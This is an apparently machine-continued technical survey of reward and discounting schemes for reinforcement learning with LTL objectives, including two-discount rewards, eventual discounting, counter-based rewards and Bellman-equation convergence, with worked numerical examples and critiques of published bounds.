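The failing loop is still worth about 0.50, although its satisfaction probability is 0. Its value is (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B(1 − ε)), which does not depend on γ because the agent visits an accepting state at every step until it enters the trap. With γ_B = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the random stop and the trap are equally likely at each step, so the run has about an even chance of stopping in an accepting state before it fails.

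This overestimate can still lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the alternative is a policy that reaches a safe accepting loop with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends in a trap. Its value is at most 0.4, so the agent chooses the failing loop, which has no chance of success. To bring the failing loop's value down to 0.01, 1 − γ_B must be about 0.0001. Keeping the ratio at 0.001 then requires 1 − γ = 10⁻⁷.

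When the alternative is the certain loop, a separate γ_B does not affect the choice. The two values are equal when γ_B(1 − ε) = γ_Bγ⁹, and γ_B cancels to leave γ⁹ = 1 − ε, the same condition as under ordinary discounting. The agent chooses correctly here because γ is 0.99999, but it would choose wrongly if ε were below about 0.00009. The threshold in the delay example is also unchanged. Of the three examples, only the frequency example needs two different discount factors.

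Very long rounds are still a problem at these settings. If a robot is certain to visit an accepting state once every 1,000 steps, its policy has a value of about 0.50. That policy ranks below one that reaches a fast loop only 60 percent of the time.

### The grid-world experiments

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme with Q-learning on two small grid worlds. They trained for 100,000 episodes in each and gradually lowered both the learning rate and the share of random actions.

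In the first grid world, the robot must settle forever in a safe cell of type a or type b and never enter an unsafe cell. The automaton has 4 states and the product MDP has 80. Each episode started in a random state and lasted 100 steps. The robot learned to take the longer but safe path and then make the automaton jump that matches the cell's type.

The learned values also served as estimates of the highest achievable satisfaction probabilities. They were visibly inaccurate in two cells, from which the robot reaches safety with probability 0.8 and an unsafe cell with probability 0.2. The return from those cells is close to either 1 or 0, and Bozkurt and colleagues attribute the errors to its variance. The errors did not affect the learned policy.

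The agent learned values close to 1 even though the episodes were short. In 100 accepting steps, the rewards add up to only 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. But Q-learning adds the estimated value of the next state to each reward, so its estimates can include rewards beyond the end of an episode. A method that only added up the rewards within each episode would underestimate the value of a successful policy.

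This task tests the delay problem but not the frequency problem. Once the robot has settled in a safe cell and made the right jump, it is in an accepting state at every step, so all successful policies visit accepting states equally often. Ordinary discounting with a sufficiently high γ should therefore lead to the same path.

In the second task, the robot minds a baby. When it leaves the baby, it has a 0.1 chance of hitting the wall and waking the baby. If the baby wakes, the robot must notify an adult; otherwise, it must return to the charger without disturbing the adult. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps. The robot learned to go back and forth between the charger and the sleeping baby, and to take the shortest path to the adult when the baby woke.

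Bozkurt and colleagues show this policy for the four of the 47 automaton states that the robot visited most, and give no estimated satisfaction probabilities for the task. They also did not train either robot with ordinary discounting. The experiments therefore show that Q-learning can find good policies with γ as high as 0.99999, but not how much the second discount factor helps.

Later work applies the same idea to stochastic games, where an adversary controls some of the moves. *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (2021) keeps every discount factor below one so that a version of Q-learning for games converges. *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, 2024) presents the original scheme together with these extensions. A separate test in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) found that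 the scheme needs many more samples when a decisive transition is rare.

### Rewards that grow with the number of visits

*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) makes the reward depend on how many accepting visits the agent has already made. It adds a counter to the product MDP that starts at 0, goes up by one at each accepting visit and stops at a maximum K. When the counter is at n, an accepting visit earns a reward R_n, where 0 < R_n ≤ U, and the discount factor for that step is 1 − R_n. Steps without a reward use the discount factor γ. With K = 0, the reward is constant, and if it equals U, the method reduces to the two-discount scheme with γ_B = 1 − U.

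The return still lies between 0 and 1, because the chance of stopping at an accepting visit again equals the reward. Small early rewards make the first few visits add little to the return, which helps when some accepting states are easy to reach but don't allow accepting visits to continue forever.

Shao and Kwiatkowska illustrate this with a robot that must eventually stay on cells labelled a and never enter one labelled c. It can go up into a corridor of nine cells labelled a that ends in an unlabelled cell it cannot leave. Or it can go down to a gate, which sends it into c with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads to an a cell where it can stay forever. The robot satisfies the specification with probability 0 if it takes the corridor and 0.8 if it takes the gate.

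With a constant reward of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the corridor is worth about 0.64 and the gate about 0.72, so the agent chooses correctly by a small margin. Shao and Kwiatkowska's experiment instead raises the reward from 0 to 0.1 over ten visits. This cuts the corridor's value by roughly two thirds but barely changes the gate's, because a robot that gets through keeps collecting the full reward forever.

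### What the optimality theorem assumes

Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that, for some U and γ, every return-maximising policy is optimal for the specification, whatever the rewards R_n up to U. Their theorem requires a finite environment. Shao (2025) states this assumption explicitly in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* and explains that, with continuous states, a run may not reach a recurrent class in finite time.

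The theorem also needs a lower limit on the final reward R_K, unless γ = 1. Suppose U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, but every reward is 0.01, which the definition allows. The discount factor at accepting states is then 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, the same as γ. This is ordinary discounting, so the agent fails in the frequency example. The proof doesn't account for this case because its lower bound for successful runs uses U where it should use R_K. The problem doesn't arise in the experiments, where R_K equals U.

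Shao and Kwiatkowska go further than Bozkurt and colleagues by proposing a rule for choosing the parameters. It uses three averages:

- C is the number of accepting visits a failing run makes before it enters its final recurrent class.
- D is the number of non-accepting states a successful run visits before it enters its final recurrent class.
- N is the number of steps between accepting visits once a successful run is there.

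The rule sets U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(CN + D). In the gate example, C and D are about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. According to the appendix, the rule generally suffices if the best policy's satisfaction probability exceeds that of the next-best policy by about 0.5.

The proof does not support this rule. It shows that a successful run earns at least γ^(D + N/U) on average and a failing run at most 1 − (1 − U)^C. Under the rule, the lower bound for success is about 1/e, or 0.37, while the upper bound for failure is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. The bounds therefore allow a policy that always fails to have a higher value than one that always succeeds.

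This happens in the gate example if the reward is constant. With U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the corridor is worth about 0.6 and the gate less than 0.5, so the agent chooses the policy that is certain to fail. The growing rewards correct this choice, but the theorem is supposed to cover constant rewards too. At γ = 0.99, the value in the experiments, the bounds are just tight enough to rank the gate above the corridor, with at least 0.654 for the gate and at most 0.651 for the corridor.

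If C and D are unknown, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest replacing them with an upper bound, the number of states divided by the smallest positive transition probability. This value can be far too low. For example, suppose a run through a chain of eleven states needs ten heads in a row from a fair coin to reach the last state, and each tail sends it back to the start. The suggested bound is 22 steps, but the run takes 2,046 steps on average. The claim that suitable parameters exist is therefore better supported than the advice on how to find them.

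### How much faster the agent learns

Shao and Kwiatkowska compared their method with three earlier ones, including those of Bozkurt et al. and Hahn et al. They ran each experiment 100 times and used PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems, to calculate the exact satisfaction probability of the learned policies. This tests the policies more directly than inspecting estimated values, which can be far from the satisfaction probability, as the failing loop shows.

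They also tested counterfactual imagining. When the robot moves from one cell to another, the algorithm works out how the automaton would have responded from each of its states and updates the value table for all of them, so a single move provides experience for every stage of the task.

On the gate task, the agent learned faster and more reliably with the counter alone than with the earlier methods, and it did best with the counter and counterfactual imagining together. In the second task, the agent had to keep visiting one of two camps on a frozen lake of 64 cells without ever falling into a hole, and it moved as intended only a third of the time. With counterfactual imagining, it found the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps, whether or not it also used the counter. The three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million steps.

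Most of this gain comes from counterfactual imagining rather than the new rewards. The version with counterfactual imagining alone sets K = 0, so it uses essentially the reward scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, yet it still learns at least eight times faster. In the third task, where a robot had to patrol an office with icy patches, the average time to reach the optimal policy was 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 seconds with counterfactual imagining alone and 27.5 seconds with both, even though the combined method needs more computation per step.

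The comparison ran the method of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ = 0.99 and γ_B = 0.9 rather than the much higher values used in their own experiments. The new method used the same settings, so the comparison is a fair test of the added techniques. In some environments, though, these lower discount factors would lead the agent to choose a loop that eventually fails. With constant rewards, they give the failing loop with ε = 0.01 a value of 0.92 and the ten-step certain loop a value of only 0.56.

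Shao and Kwiatkowska also varied the parameters on the gate task. The agent failed to find the optimal policy when they raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9. A moderate safety margin, with U lowered to 0.01 or γ raised to 0.995, did not noticeably slow learning on this small task, but γ = 0.995 is far from the 0.99999 that Bozkurt and colleagues used.

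## Eventual discounting: counting visits instead of time

In the two-discount scheme, long gaps between accepting visits reduce the return unless the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) is small. Voloshin and colleagues make this ratio zero by setting γ = 1. They still discount by γ_B when the agent leaves an accepting state, but not at any other step. They call this *eventual discounting*.

The agent earns 1 at every accepting state. If we number the accepting visits of a run 0, 1, 2 and so on, visit k adds γ_B^k to the return, however many steps the agent needed to get there. If the run makes N accepting visits in total, its return is

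1 + γ_B + γ_B² + … + γ_B^(N−1) = (1 − γ_B^N)/(1 − γ_B).

Multiplying the return by 1 − γ_B gives 1 − γ_B^N, which lies between 0 and 1. All values below are on this scale unless stated otherwise. A run that satisfies the formula has infinitely many accepting visits, so its return is exactly 1. A run that fails after N visits should have a return of 0, but its return is 1 − γ_B^N. With γ_B = 0.99, that is 0.05 after 5 visits, 0.63 after 100 and 0.99 after 500.

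### Delay and frequency no longer matter

In the delay example, suppose the goal is an accepting state that the agent revisits at every later step. Under eventual discounting, the certain route has a value of 1 and the risky route a value of p. The ten extra steps do not affect either value, and neither would a detour of ten million steps. If we treat discounting as random stopping, a run can stop only in an accepting state, so a detour adds no risk of stopping.

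In the frequency example, action A has a value of 1 and action B has a value of α. A's loop visits an accepting state half as often, but this doesn't affect the values. The policy of the robot that visits an accepting state once every 1,000 steps now has a value of 1, compared with about 0.50 at the settings of Bozkurt and colleagues.

These values exactly equal the satisfaction probabilities for every γ_B between 0 and 1, even 0.5, because the failing runs in both examples go straight to a trap without visiting an accepting state. Errors can come only from failing runs that visit an accepting state before failing.

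### How large the error can be

Let P be a policy's satisfaction probability, and let O be the expected number of accepting visits on the runs that fail. Satisfying runs return 1 and failing runs return 1 − γ_B^N, so the policy's value is

P + (1 − P) × (average of 1 − γ_B^N over failing runs).

The second term is never negative. Eventual discounting can therefore overrate a policy but never underrate it, whereas the two-discount scheme can do both.

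The size of the overestimate depends on O. By Jensen's inequality, the average of γ_B^N over failing runs is at least γ_B^O. The overestimate is therefore at most 1 − γ_B^O. Writing γ_B^O as e^(−O log(1/γ_B)), with the natural logarithm, and using e^(−x) ≥ 1 − x gives

1 − γ_B^O ≤ log(1/γ_B) · O.

If V is the value before scaling, it follows that

P ≤ (1 − γ_B)V ≤ P + log(1/γ_B) · O.

Voloshin and colleagues prove this bound, their central lemma, with a tangent line instead of Jensen's inequality. For γ_B near one, log(1/γ_B) almost equals 1 − γ_B, so the error is small when failing runs make far fewer than 1/(1 − γ_B) accepting visits. The bound gives a number for each γ_B, whereas the theorem of Bozkurt and colleagues covers only the limit.

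The lemma also limits how much satisfaction probability the agent can lose by maximising return. Compare the policy with the highest satisfaction probability to the policy with the highest return. Each has a value within log(1/γ_B) · O of its own satisfaction probability, and the second policy has at least as high a value as the first. Voloshin and colleagues add the two errors and conclude that

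loss in satisfaction probability ≤ 2 log(1/γ_B) · sup O,

where sup O is the least upper bound on O over all policies the agent may choose.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. A policy's value is never below its satisfaction probability, so the best satisfaction probability is at most the highest value. The chosen policy has that value, which exceeds its satisfaction probability by at most log(1/γ_B) times its O. The loss is therefore bounded by the chosen policy's overestimate alone.

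### The failing loop again

In the failing loop, O = 1/ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.01. The loop's satisfaction probability is 0, so its whole value is error. The table compares this value with the two upper bounds.

| γ_B | Value of failing loop | Jensen bound, 1 − γ_B^O | Logarithmic bound, log(1/γ_B) · O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.917 | 1.000 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.503 | 0.634 | 1.005 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
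| 0.9999 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

At γ_B = 0.99, the logarithmic bound is above 1, so it rules out nothing. The failing loop has a value of about 0.50, as it did under the two-discount scheme, and still ranks above a policy that succeeds with probability 0.4.

The order becomes correct when (1 − γ_B)/(1 − 0.99γ_B) drops below 0.4, at γ_B ≈ 0.9934. The published bound guarantees the right choice only when 2 log(1/γ_B) × 100 is below 0.4, which requires γ_B above about 0.998. Without the factor of 2, γ_B above about 0.996 is enough. Both thresholds are higher than necessary here, but they give the right order of magnitude for 1 − γ_B.

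Between the certain loop and the failing loop, the agent chooses correctly at every γ_B, because the certain loop has a value of 1 and the failing loop has a value below 1. This holds however small ε is and however rarely the certain loop visits an accepting state. Under the two-discount scheme, the correct choice required γ⁹ > 1 − ε.

### An earlier version with random exits

The 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues contains the same objective in another form. The agent earns nothing for accepting visits themselves. Each accepting visit instead sends the run to an extra terminal state with probability 1 − γ_B, and the agent maximises the probability of ending there. A run with N accepting visits avoids the exit every time with probability γ_B^N, so it exits with probability 1 − γ_B^N. This is exactly the scaled return under eventual discounting. (Hahn and colleagues attach acceptance to transitions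 rather than states, which changes nothing in the argument.)

Their error bound also came first. They show that the exit probability exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most (1 − γ_B)f, where f is the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a recurrent class. The proof uses 1 − γ_B^k ≤ k(1 − γ_B), which is slightly tighter than the bound with the logarithm. However, f also counts early visits on successful runs. These visits cause no error, and O excludes them.

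Hahn and colleagues also prove that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, as in the certain loop, then any γ_B between 0 and 1 gives a correct optimal policy. A policy that satisfies the formula with probability one has a value of exactly 1. Any policy with a positive chance of failing has a value below 1, because a failing run makes only finitely many accepting visits and so has some chance of missing the exit.

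An agent that learns from samples may still need a high γ_B, because the difference in value can be tiny when γ_B is low. In the two chains described earlier, the first makes 20 accepting visits and then fails, while the second reaches accepting states only at its end but then visits them forever. At γ_B = 0.5, the first chain is worth 1 − 0.5²⁰, about a millionth less than the second. At γ_B = 0.99, the first is worth about 0.18 and the second is still worth 1.

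Hahn and colleagues observed this effect when they ran Q-learning on their version of the model for 20,000 episodes at each of several values of γ_B. At low values, the algorithm rated both chains equally, so their tool chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. As γ_B rose, the success probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimated value of the failing chain kept falling and reached 0 at γ_B = 0.9999.

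They also ran the method on 20 other models, including their grid version of the frequency example. In every model, a model checker with full access to the transition probabilities confirmed the satisfaction probability the learning algorithm computed. For example, the probability was 0.823 for a frozen lake with 16 cells.

In the exit version with γ_B = 0.99, a run makes 100 accepting visits on average before it exits, so the agent rarely sees a reward in a short episode. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2020) instead gives a reward of 1 at every accepting visit, whether or not the run exits. Since each visit leads to the exit with probability 1 − γ_B, the exit probability equals (1 − γ_B) times the expected number of visits before the exit. The two objectives therefore rank policies identically, but under the second the agent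 receives its first reward at its first accepting visit.

The 2020 paper then removes the exit. With the exit, the run reaches visit k with probability γ_B^k, so giving a reward of γ_B^k for that visit in the original product MDP yields the same expected total. This is eventual discounting, published three years before Voloshin and colleagues gave it that name. Hahn and colleagues present it as a simplification of the two-discount scheme because it replaces Bozkurt and colleagues' two interdependent parameters with one. Voloshin and colleagues add a bound that also applies to infinite policy classes, provided sup O is finite.

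### When sup O is infinite

A finite product MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, each with a finite O. The largest O is therefore finite, and the loss shrinks to zero in proportion to log(1/γ_B). Randomised policies and policies over continuous actions form infinite classes, where O can grow without limit.

Suppose that at each accepting visit the agent can stay in a safe loop or leave for a trap, and its policy leaves with probability δ. For any δ above zero, the agent eventually leaves, after 1/δ accepting visits on average, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. As δ approaches 0, O grows without limit. With γ_B = 0.99 and δ = 0.0001, the policy has a value of 0.99 but a satisfaction probability of 0.

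Maximising return can still work when sup O is infinite. If the policy class includes δ = 0, that policy has a value of 1 and satisfies the formula with certainty. But many neural-network policies give every action a positive probability, which excludes δ = 0. Suppose there is also a second route that leads with probability 0.4 to an accepting loop with no way out, and otherwise to a trap. The agent can bring its return arbitrarily close to 1 by taking the first route and lowering δ, but its satisfaction probability then stays near 0, when the second route would have brought it close to 0.4. This happens at every γ_B below 1, so moving γ_B closer to 1 does not help.

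Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that choosing a policy with a very large O does little practical harm, because it looks like a successful policy "until the heat death of the universe". They also argue that computers have finite precision, so any policy class on a real machine is finite and has a finite sup O. They suggest that compactness and continuity conditions might rule out the problem, but leave this to future work.

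The first reply is reasonable when δ is tiny, but it does not cover moderate values of O. The failing loop with ε = 0.01 scores higher than the 0.4 policy at γ_B = 0.99, yet it is easy to detect because 99 percent of simulated runs fall into the trap within 500 steps. Overrating depends on the size of O relative to 1/(1 − γ_B), so a policy can be badly overrated while it is still easy to tell from a good one.

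With finite precision, the bound is finite but may not be useful. If the smallest δ a program can represent is 10⁻⁷, the agent ranks this policy below the 0.4 route only when 1 − γ_B is less than about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Shao describes guarantees for continuous state and action spaces as an open problem.

### Experiments with and without counterfactual replay

Voloshin and colleagues combine eventual discounting with counterfactual experience replay. For Q-learning, the replay is much like Shao and Kwiatkowska's counterfactual imagining, and the program also stores the available jumps. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, need rewards from whole runs. For these, the program changes the automaton's starting state, works out the states that would have followed, and adds a copy of the run for each point where the automaton could have jumped.

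They tested the method in four environments:

- Minecraft is a 10-by-10 grid where the agent must alternate between two areas and avoid a third.
- Pacman is a 5-by-8 grid where the agent must reach food without meeting a ghost. The ghost chases the agent with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves at random.
- Flatworld is a continuous plane with two tasks: settling in a yellow region, or alternating between yellow and red while avoiding blue.
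- Carlo is a simple driving simulator where the agent must circle a track without crashing.

The agents used Q-learning where actions were discrete and PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, where they were continuous. Flatworld was tested in both forms, which brought the total to seven experiments, each run with ten random seeds. Counterfactual replay clearly sped up learning in every environment except Carlo, and the final policies' behavior visibly matched the formulas.

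The experiments provide little evidence about discounting, because the only baseline was the same method without counterfactual replay. Both versions used eventual discounting, and the comparison did not include ordinary discounting or the two-discount scheme. Six of the seven experiments also had deterministic dynamics. In a deterministic environment, a fixed choice of actions either satisfies the formula or fails, so the agent never has to weigh a guaranteed slow loop against a 60 percent chance of a fast one. Pacman is the exception, but its task is to reach food once, so it involves delay but not the frequency of visits.

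Voloshin and colleagues judged success by learning curves and sample runs. They note that computing the satisfaction probability of a final policy is an open problem outside finite environments. But Minecraft and Pacman are finite, so an exact check was possible there.

For Q-learning, γ_B ranged from 0.95 in Flatworld to 0.999 in Pacman. At 0.95, a policy that makes 20 accepting visits and then fails still has a value of 0.64. Using 0.95 did not visibly hurt performance in Flatworld, but it would be risky in an environment with a loop that eventually fails.

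### Adding a second objective

Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, consider agents that also have an ordinary reward, for example for saving energy. Among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula, the agent should choose the one with the highest ordinary return. They replace satisfaction probability with the eventual-discounting value V and maximise

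ordinary return + λV,

where λ is a positive weight.

A large enough λ makes V take priority over the ordinary return. Suppose the ordinary return can vary by at most D between policies, and every policy that does not maximise V falls short of the maximum by more than g. Choosing such a policy lowers λV by more than λg and raises the ordinary return by at most D, so any λ above D/g is sufficient. If ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1 and their discount factor is 0.99, D is 100. If g is 10, which corresponds to 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1 at γ_B = 0.99, any λ above 10 is sufficient.

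The guarantee applies to V, not to the probability of satisfying the specification. At γ_B = 0.99, the failing loop has V ≈ 50.3, while the policy that succeeds with probability 0.4 has V = 40. A large λ therefore forces the agent into the failing loop, even if the better policy earns more ordinary reward. Shah and colleagues point out that an infinite policy class may also have no gap g. The agent then keeps pursuing small gains in V, however much ordinary reward it loses.

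In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the larger difficulty was that the agent rarely found an accepting state. They trained PPO agents on three continuous tasks. One was a harder version of Flatworld with three regions to visit in a cycle, and in the other two a simulated robot had to visit coloured zones or press buttons. With counterfactual replay but no further help, the agents made no accepting visits in any of the tasks and collected the ordinary reward instead. Without the ordinary reward, they averaged 0.8, 0.0 and 0.6 accepting visits per run.

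Their remedy, CyclER, also rewards progress between accepting visits. The program lists the paths through the automaton that lead from one accepting state to the next. After each stretch of a run, it picks the path on which the agent made the most progress and divides a reward of 1 evenly among that path's transitions. The agent can collect each share only once before the next accepting visit, so it gains nothing by repeating an easy step. In the two robot tasks, a refinement of CyclER also rewards the agent for getting closer to the next transition. Agents trained with CyclER averaged 2.0, 1.8 and 2.6 accepting visits per run.

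These figures support denser rewards, but they do not count against eventual discounting in particular, because any scheme that rewards the agent only at accepting states would give it equally little to learn from at the start. On the simpler Flatworld task from Voloshin and colleagues, the unshaped reward with counterfactual replay consistently produced successful agents, though CyclER learned faster.

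### No reason to hurry

Eventual discounting does not discount time spent outside accepting states, so a robot that completes a lap every ten steps has the same value as one that takes ten thousand. In *DeepLTL*, Jackermeier and Abate (2024) train one agent to follow many LTL formulas, including formulas it has not seen before. They extend the bound of Voloshin and colleagues to an average over formulas, and they use the frequency example with α = 0.99 to show why ordinary discounting can fail. In that example, ordinary discounting picks the riskier action at every γ above about 0.01. They still discount every step because eventual discounting ignores speed, and in practice people often prefer a faster policy even if it is slightly less likely to succeed.

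This is a legitimate objective, but discounting does not limit how far the satisfaction probability can fall, and in the failing-loop example it falls to zero. Jackermeier and Abate state that their objective does not guarantee the highest satisfaction probability, though they expect the probability to remain high in general.

Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) also use ordinary discounting in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, but for a different reason. They acknowledge that it introduces a bias that eventual discounting or the two-discount scheme would correct, but report that ordinary discounting "provides a better training signal in practice", in agreement with the DeepLTL paper. The DeepLTL paper offers little independent support because it describes how to add eventual discounting to its method but leaves testing it to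 future work.

With their settings, the choice can lead an agent to risk failure to save time. On a grid of letters, they use γ = 0.94 and a penalty of 1 when the automaton enters a failed state. Suppose we apply these settings to the delay example, and the trap is a failed state that the agent would enter at the moment it would otherwise reach the goal. The agent takes the risky route, which saves ten steps, when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.94¹⁰, which means p is above about 0.77 and the chance of failure is below about 23 percent.

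On the ten finite tasks that Abate and colleagues chose from earlier work, their agents had success rates between 0.85 and 1.00. For tasks that never end, the paper reports the average number of accepting visits instead. When the agent had to alternate between an orange and a grey zone, for example, their method averaged 24.1 visits and DeepLTL averaged 17.7. This measure favors frequent visits, as ordinary discounting does, so it doesn't show whether an agent has traded reliability for speed.

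*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) keeps the two-discount scheme and combines it with simulators that let the program compute how a small change in an action would change the reward. With γ just below one, the agent still has a weak preference for speed, and the equations for its values have a single solution, which is not guaranteed when γ = 1.

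## Whether value updates still converge when some steps are not discounted

Eventual discounting gives a slow, reliable policy a higher value than a fast, risky one, but an agent can use this ranking only if it can compute the values. Q-learning and similar algorithms start with a guess for each value and correct it repeatedly. When γ = 1, these corrections may never fix a wrong guess, so the agent may learn a bad policy even if the objective ranks policies correctly.

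### Why a discount factor below one is enough

The *Bellman equation* for the two-discount scheme comes from averaging its equations for the return over the possible next states. Under a fixed policy, an accepting state's value is 1 − γ_B plus γ_B times the average value of its next state, and any other state's value is γ times the average value of its next state. Setting γ = 1 gives the equation for eventual discounting. *Dynamic programming* solves it by repeatedly putting the current guesses into the right-hand side and using the results as the new guesses. Q-learning uses sampled transitions instead of exact averages and moves each estimate only part of the way toward the new result.

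Suppose γ_B < γ < 1 and every guess is within e of the true value. Averaging cannot increase the largest error, and discounting multiplies it by at most γ, so after one update every guess is within γe of the true value. An update that always shrinks distances by a fixed factor is called a *contraction*, and it cannot have two different solutions. Updating leaves each solution unchanged, so the distance between any two must stay the same, but it must also shrink unless it is zero. The argument still works if the agent picks the best action in each update, because the maximum of several numbers never changes by more than the number that changes most.

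When γ is below one, dynamic programming converges to the same values from any starting point. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (Xuan and Wang, 2024) shows that if all values start at zero, the error after k updates is at most γ^k times the largest true value. At γ = 0.99999, this bound guarantees an error below 1 percent of that value only after about 460,000 updates.

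### A trap can have any value

When γ = 1, an update no longer shrinks errors at non-accepting states. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* illustrates the consequence with three states. From the first state, the agent can move to an accepting state or to a trap, and it stays forever in whichever it chooses. The equations for these two states are

v(accepting) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B v(accepting)

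v(trap) = v(trap)

The first equation gives a value of 1, but any number solves the second, the trap's equation. The trap's true value is 0 because it never gives a reward. If the algorithm settles on 2 instead, the agent chooses the trap because 2 is greater than 1.

A programmer could rule out the value 2, since no return exceeds 1, but smaller errors would remain. Suppose every trap starts with the same value c. A run that makes N accepting visits and then fails has a value of 1 − γ_B^N + γ_B^N c instead of 1 − γ_B^N. Averaging over all runs gives a policy with true value V an apparent value of c + (1 − c)V. The table applies this formula to three policies whose failing runs make no accepting visits.

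| Starting value c of the traps | Certain success | Success with probability 0.6 | Certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

If all traps start at the same value c and c is below 1, the values are wrong but the policies are still ranked correctly. At c = 1, every policy has value 1, and further updates don't change this. Above 1, the ranking is reversed. When traps start at different values, the ranking can be wrong even if all of them are below 1. For example, an action that leads to a trap starting at 0.9 is ranked above one that succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a trap starting at 0.1, because the second action's value is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64.

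High starting values are common in reinforcement learning because they encourage an agent to try unfamiliar actions. Shao and Kwiatkowska start every estimate at 2U, which is 0.2 in their experiments. With their γ of 0.99 and learning rate of 0.1, each update in a trap with a single action multiplies the estimate by 0.999, so it falls to 0.02 after about 2,300 updates. At γ = 1, which their definition also allows, the estimate would stay at 0.2.

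### Waiting costs nothing

The same problem can arise in a state that the agent can leave. Suppose a robot in a non-accepting state can either wait there or set off on its patrol. At γ = 1, Q-learning moves the estimate for waiting towards the larger of the two estimates, so the estimate for waiting can rise but never fall. If a few lucky samples push it above the true value, it stays too high.

Waiting for one step and then leaving has the same value as leaving immediately, so the two actions tie even when the values are correct. A robot that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never starts its patrol, so its satisfaction probability is 0. If γ is slightly below one, waiting has a slightly lower value than leaving and there is no tie.

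The Minecraft task of Voloshin and colleagues has this structure, since its five actions include doing nothing and the agent learns a table of values with γ = 1. The agent still learned to patrol. The environment is deterministic, so if the table started at zero, random sampling could not have raised an estimate above its true value.

### The condition for a unique solution

*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* proves that, at γ = 1, the true values are the only solution of the Bellman equation that equals 0 on every rejecting recurrent class (one with no accepting state). Without this condition, the states in each such class can take any value, as long as they all share it. They must share it because a state with the highest value in the class can equal the average of its successors only if they all have that value too.

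The proof groups all the steps of a run between one visit to an accepting state and the next into a single longer step. Each longer step includes a factor γ_B, so the update is again a contraction on the accepting states, and their values are unique. These values, together with the zeros on rejecting classes, determine the values of all other states. Every state in a recurrent class that contains an accepting state has value 1.

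A program given all the possible transitions can find the rejecting classes by searching the graph and set their values to 0. A learner has only samples, and a transition missing from the samples may still exist. For example, if a state has an exit that the agent takes with probability 0.0001 per visit, the agent has about a 90 percent chance of never taking it in 1,000 visits. Setting the state's value to 0 could then cause the agent to overlook a route to success. The classes also depend on the policy, since the waiting robot is in a rejecting class only while its policy is to wait.

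The learner has access to the automaton, so it can safely assign a value of 0 to every product state in which the automaton has failed. This covers entering a blue room that the formula forbids, but not falling into a hole in the floor that the formula doesn't mention.

### Convergence from zero

Xuan and Wang show that dynamic programming can evaluate a fixed policy at γ = 1 without finding the rejecting classes if every value starts at 0. States in a rejecting class receive no reward and lead only to each other, so their values stay at 0 after every update and the uniqueness condition holds automatically.

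Outside these classes, a single update may leave the largest error unchanged, but enough updates together always reduce it. Let L be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting classes, and let p_min be the smallest positive transition probability. From any of these L states, some path leaves the set within L steps, and the agent follows it with probability at least p_min^L. The path leads either to an accepting state, where the next step brings a factor γ_B, or to a rejecting class, where the error is 0. So L + 1 updates multiply the largest error by at most

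1 − (1 − γ_B) p_min^L.

This is a *multi-step contraction*. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of updates, at a rate that depends on γ_B, p_min and L.

Xuan and Wang check the bound on a chain with one accepting state a and two other states, b and c. State a leads to b, b leads back to a, and c leads to b, all with certainty. All three true values are 1. With γ_B = 0.99, the errors develop as follows:

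| Updates | Error at a | Error at b | Error at c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9801 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The discount acts only at a, and its effect takes two more updates to reach c. The largest error therefore takes three updates to fall by 1 percent, which matches the bound for L = 2 and p_min = 1. After that, it falls by 1 percent every two updates, slightly faster than the bound.

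When transitions are random, the bound is far too pessimistic to predict running times. With p_min = 0.1, L = 20 and γ_B = 0.99, it guarantees only that 21 updates reduce the error by one part in 10²². The actual speed depends on how often runs reach accepting states. If a policy visits one every m steps, the error is multiplied by γ_B roughly every m updates, so long gaps between visits slow the computation even though they do not lower the policy's value under eventual discounting. For a patrol with m = 1,000 and γ_B = 0.99, reducing the error to 1 percent of its initial size takes about 460,000 updates.

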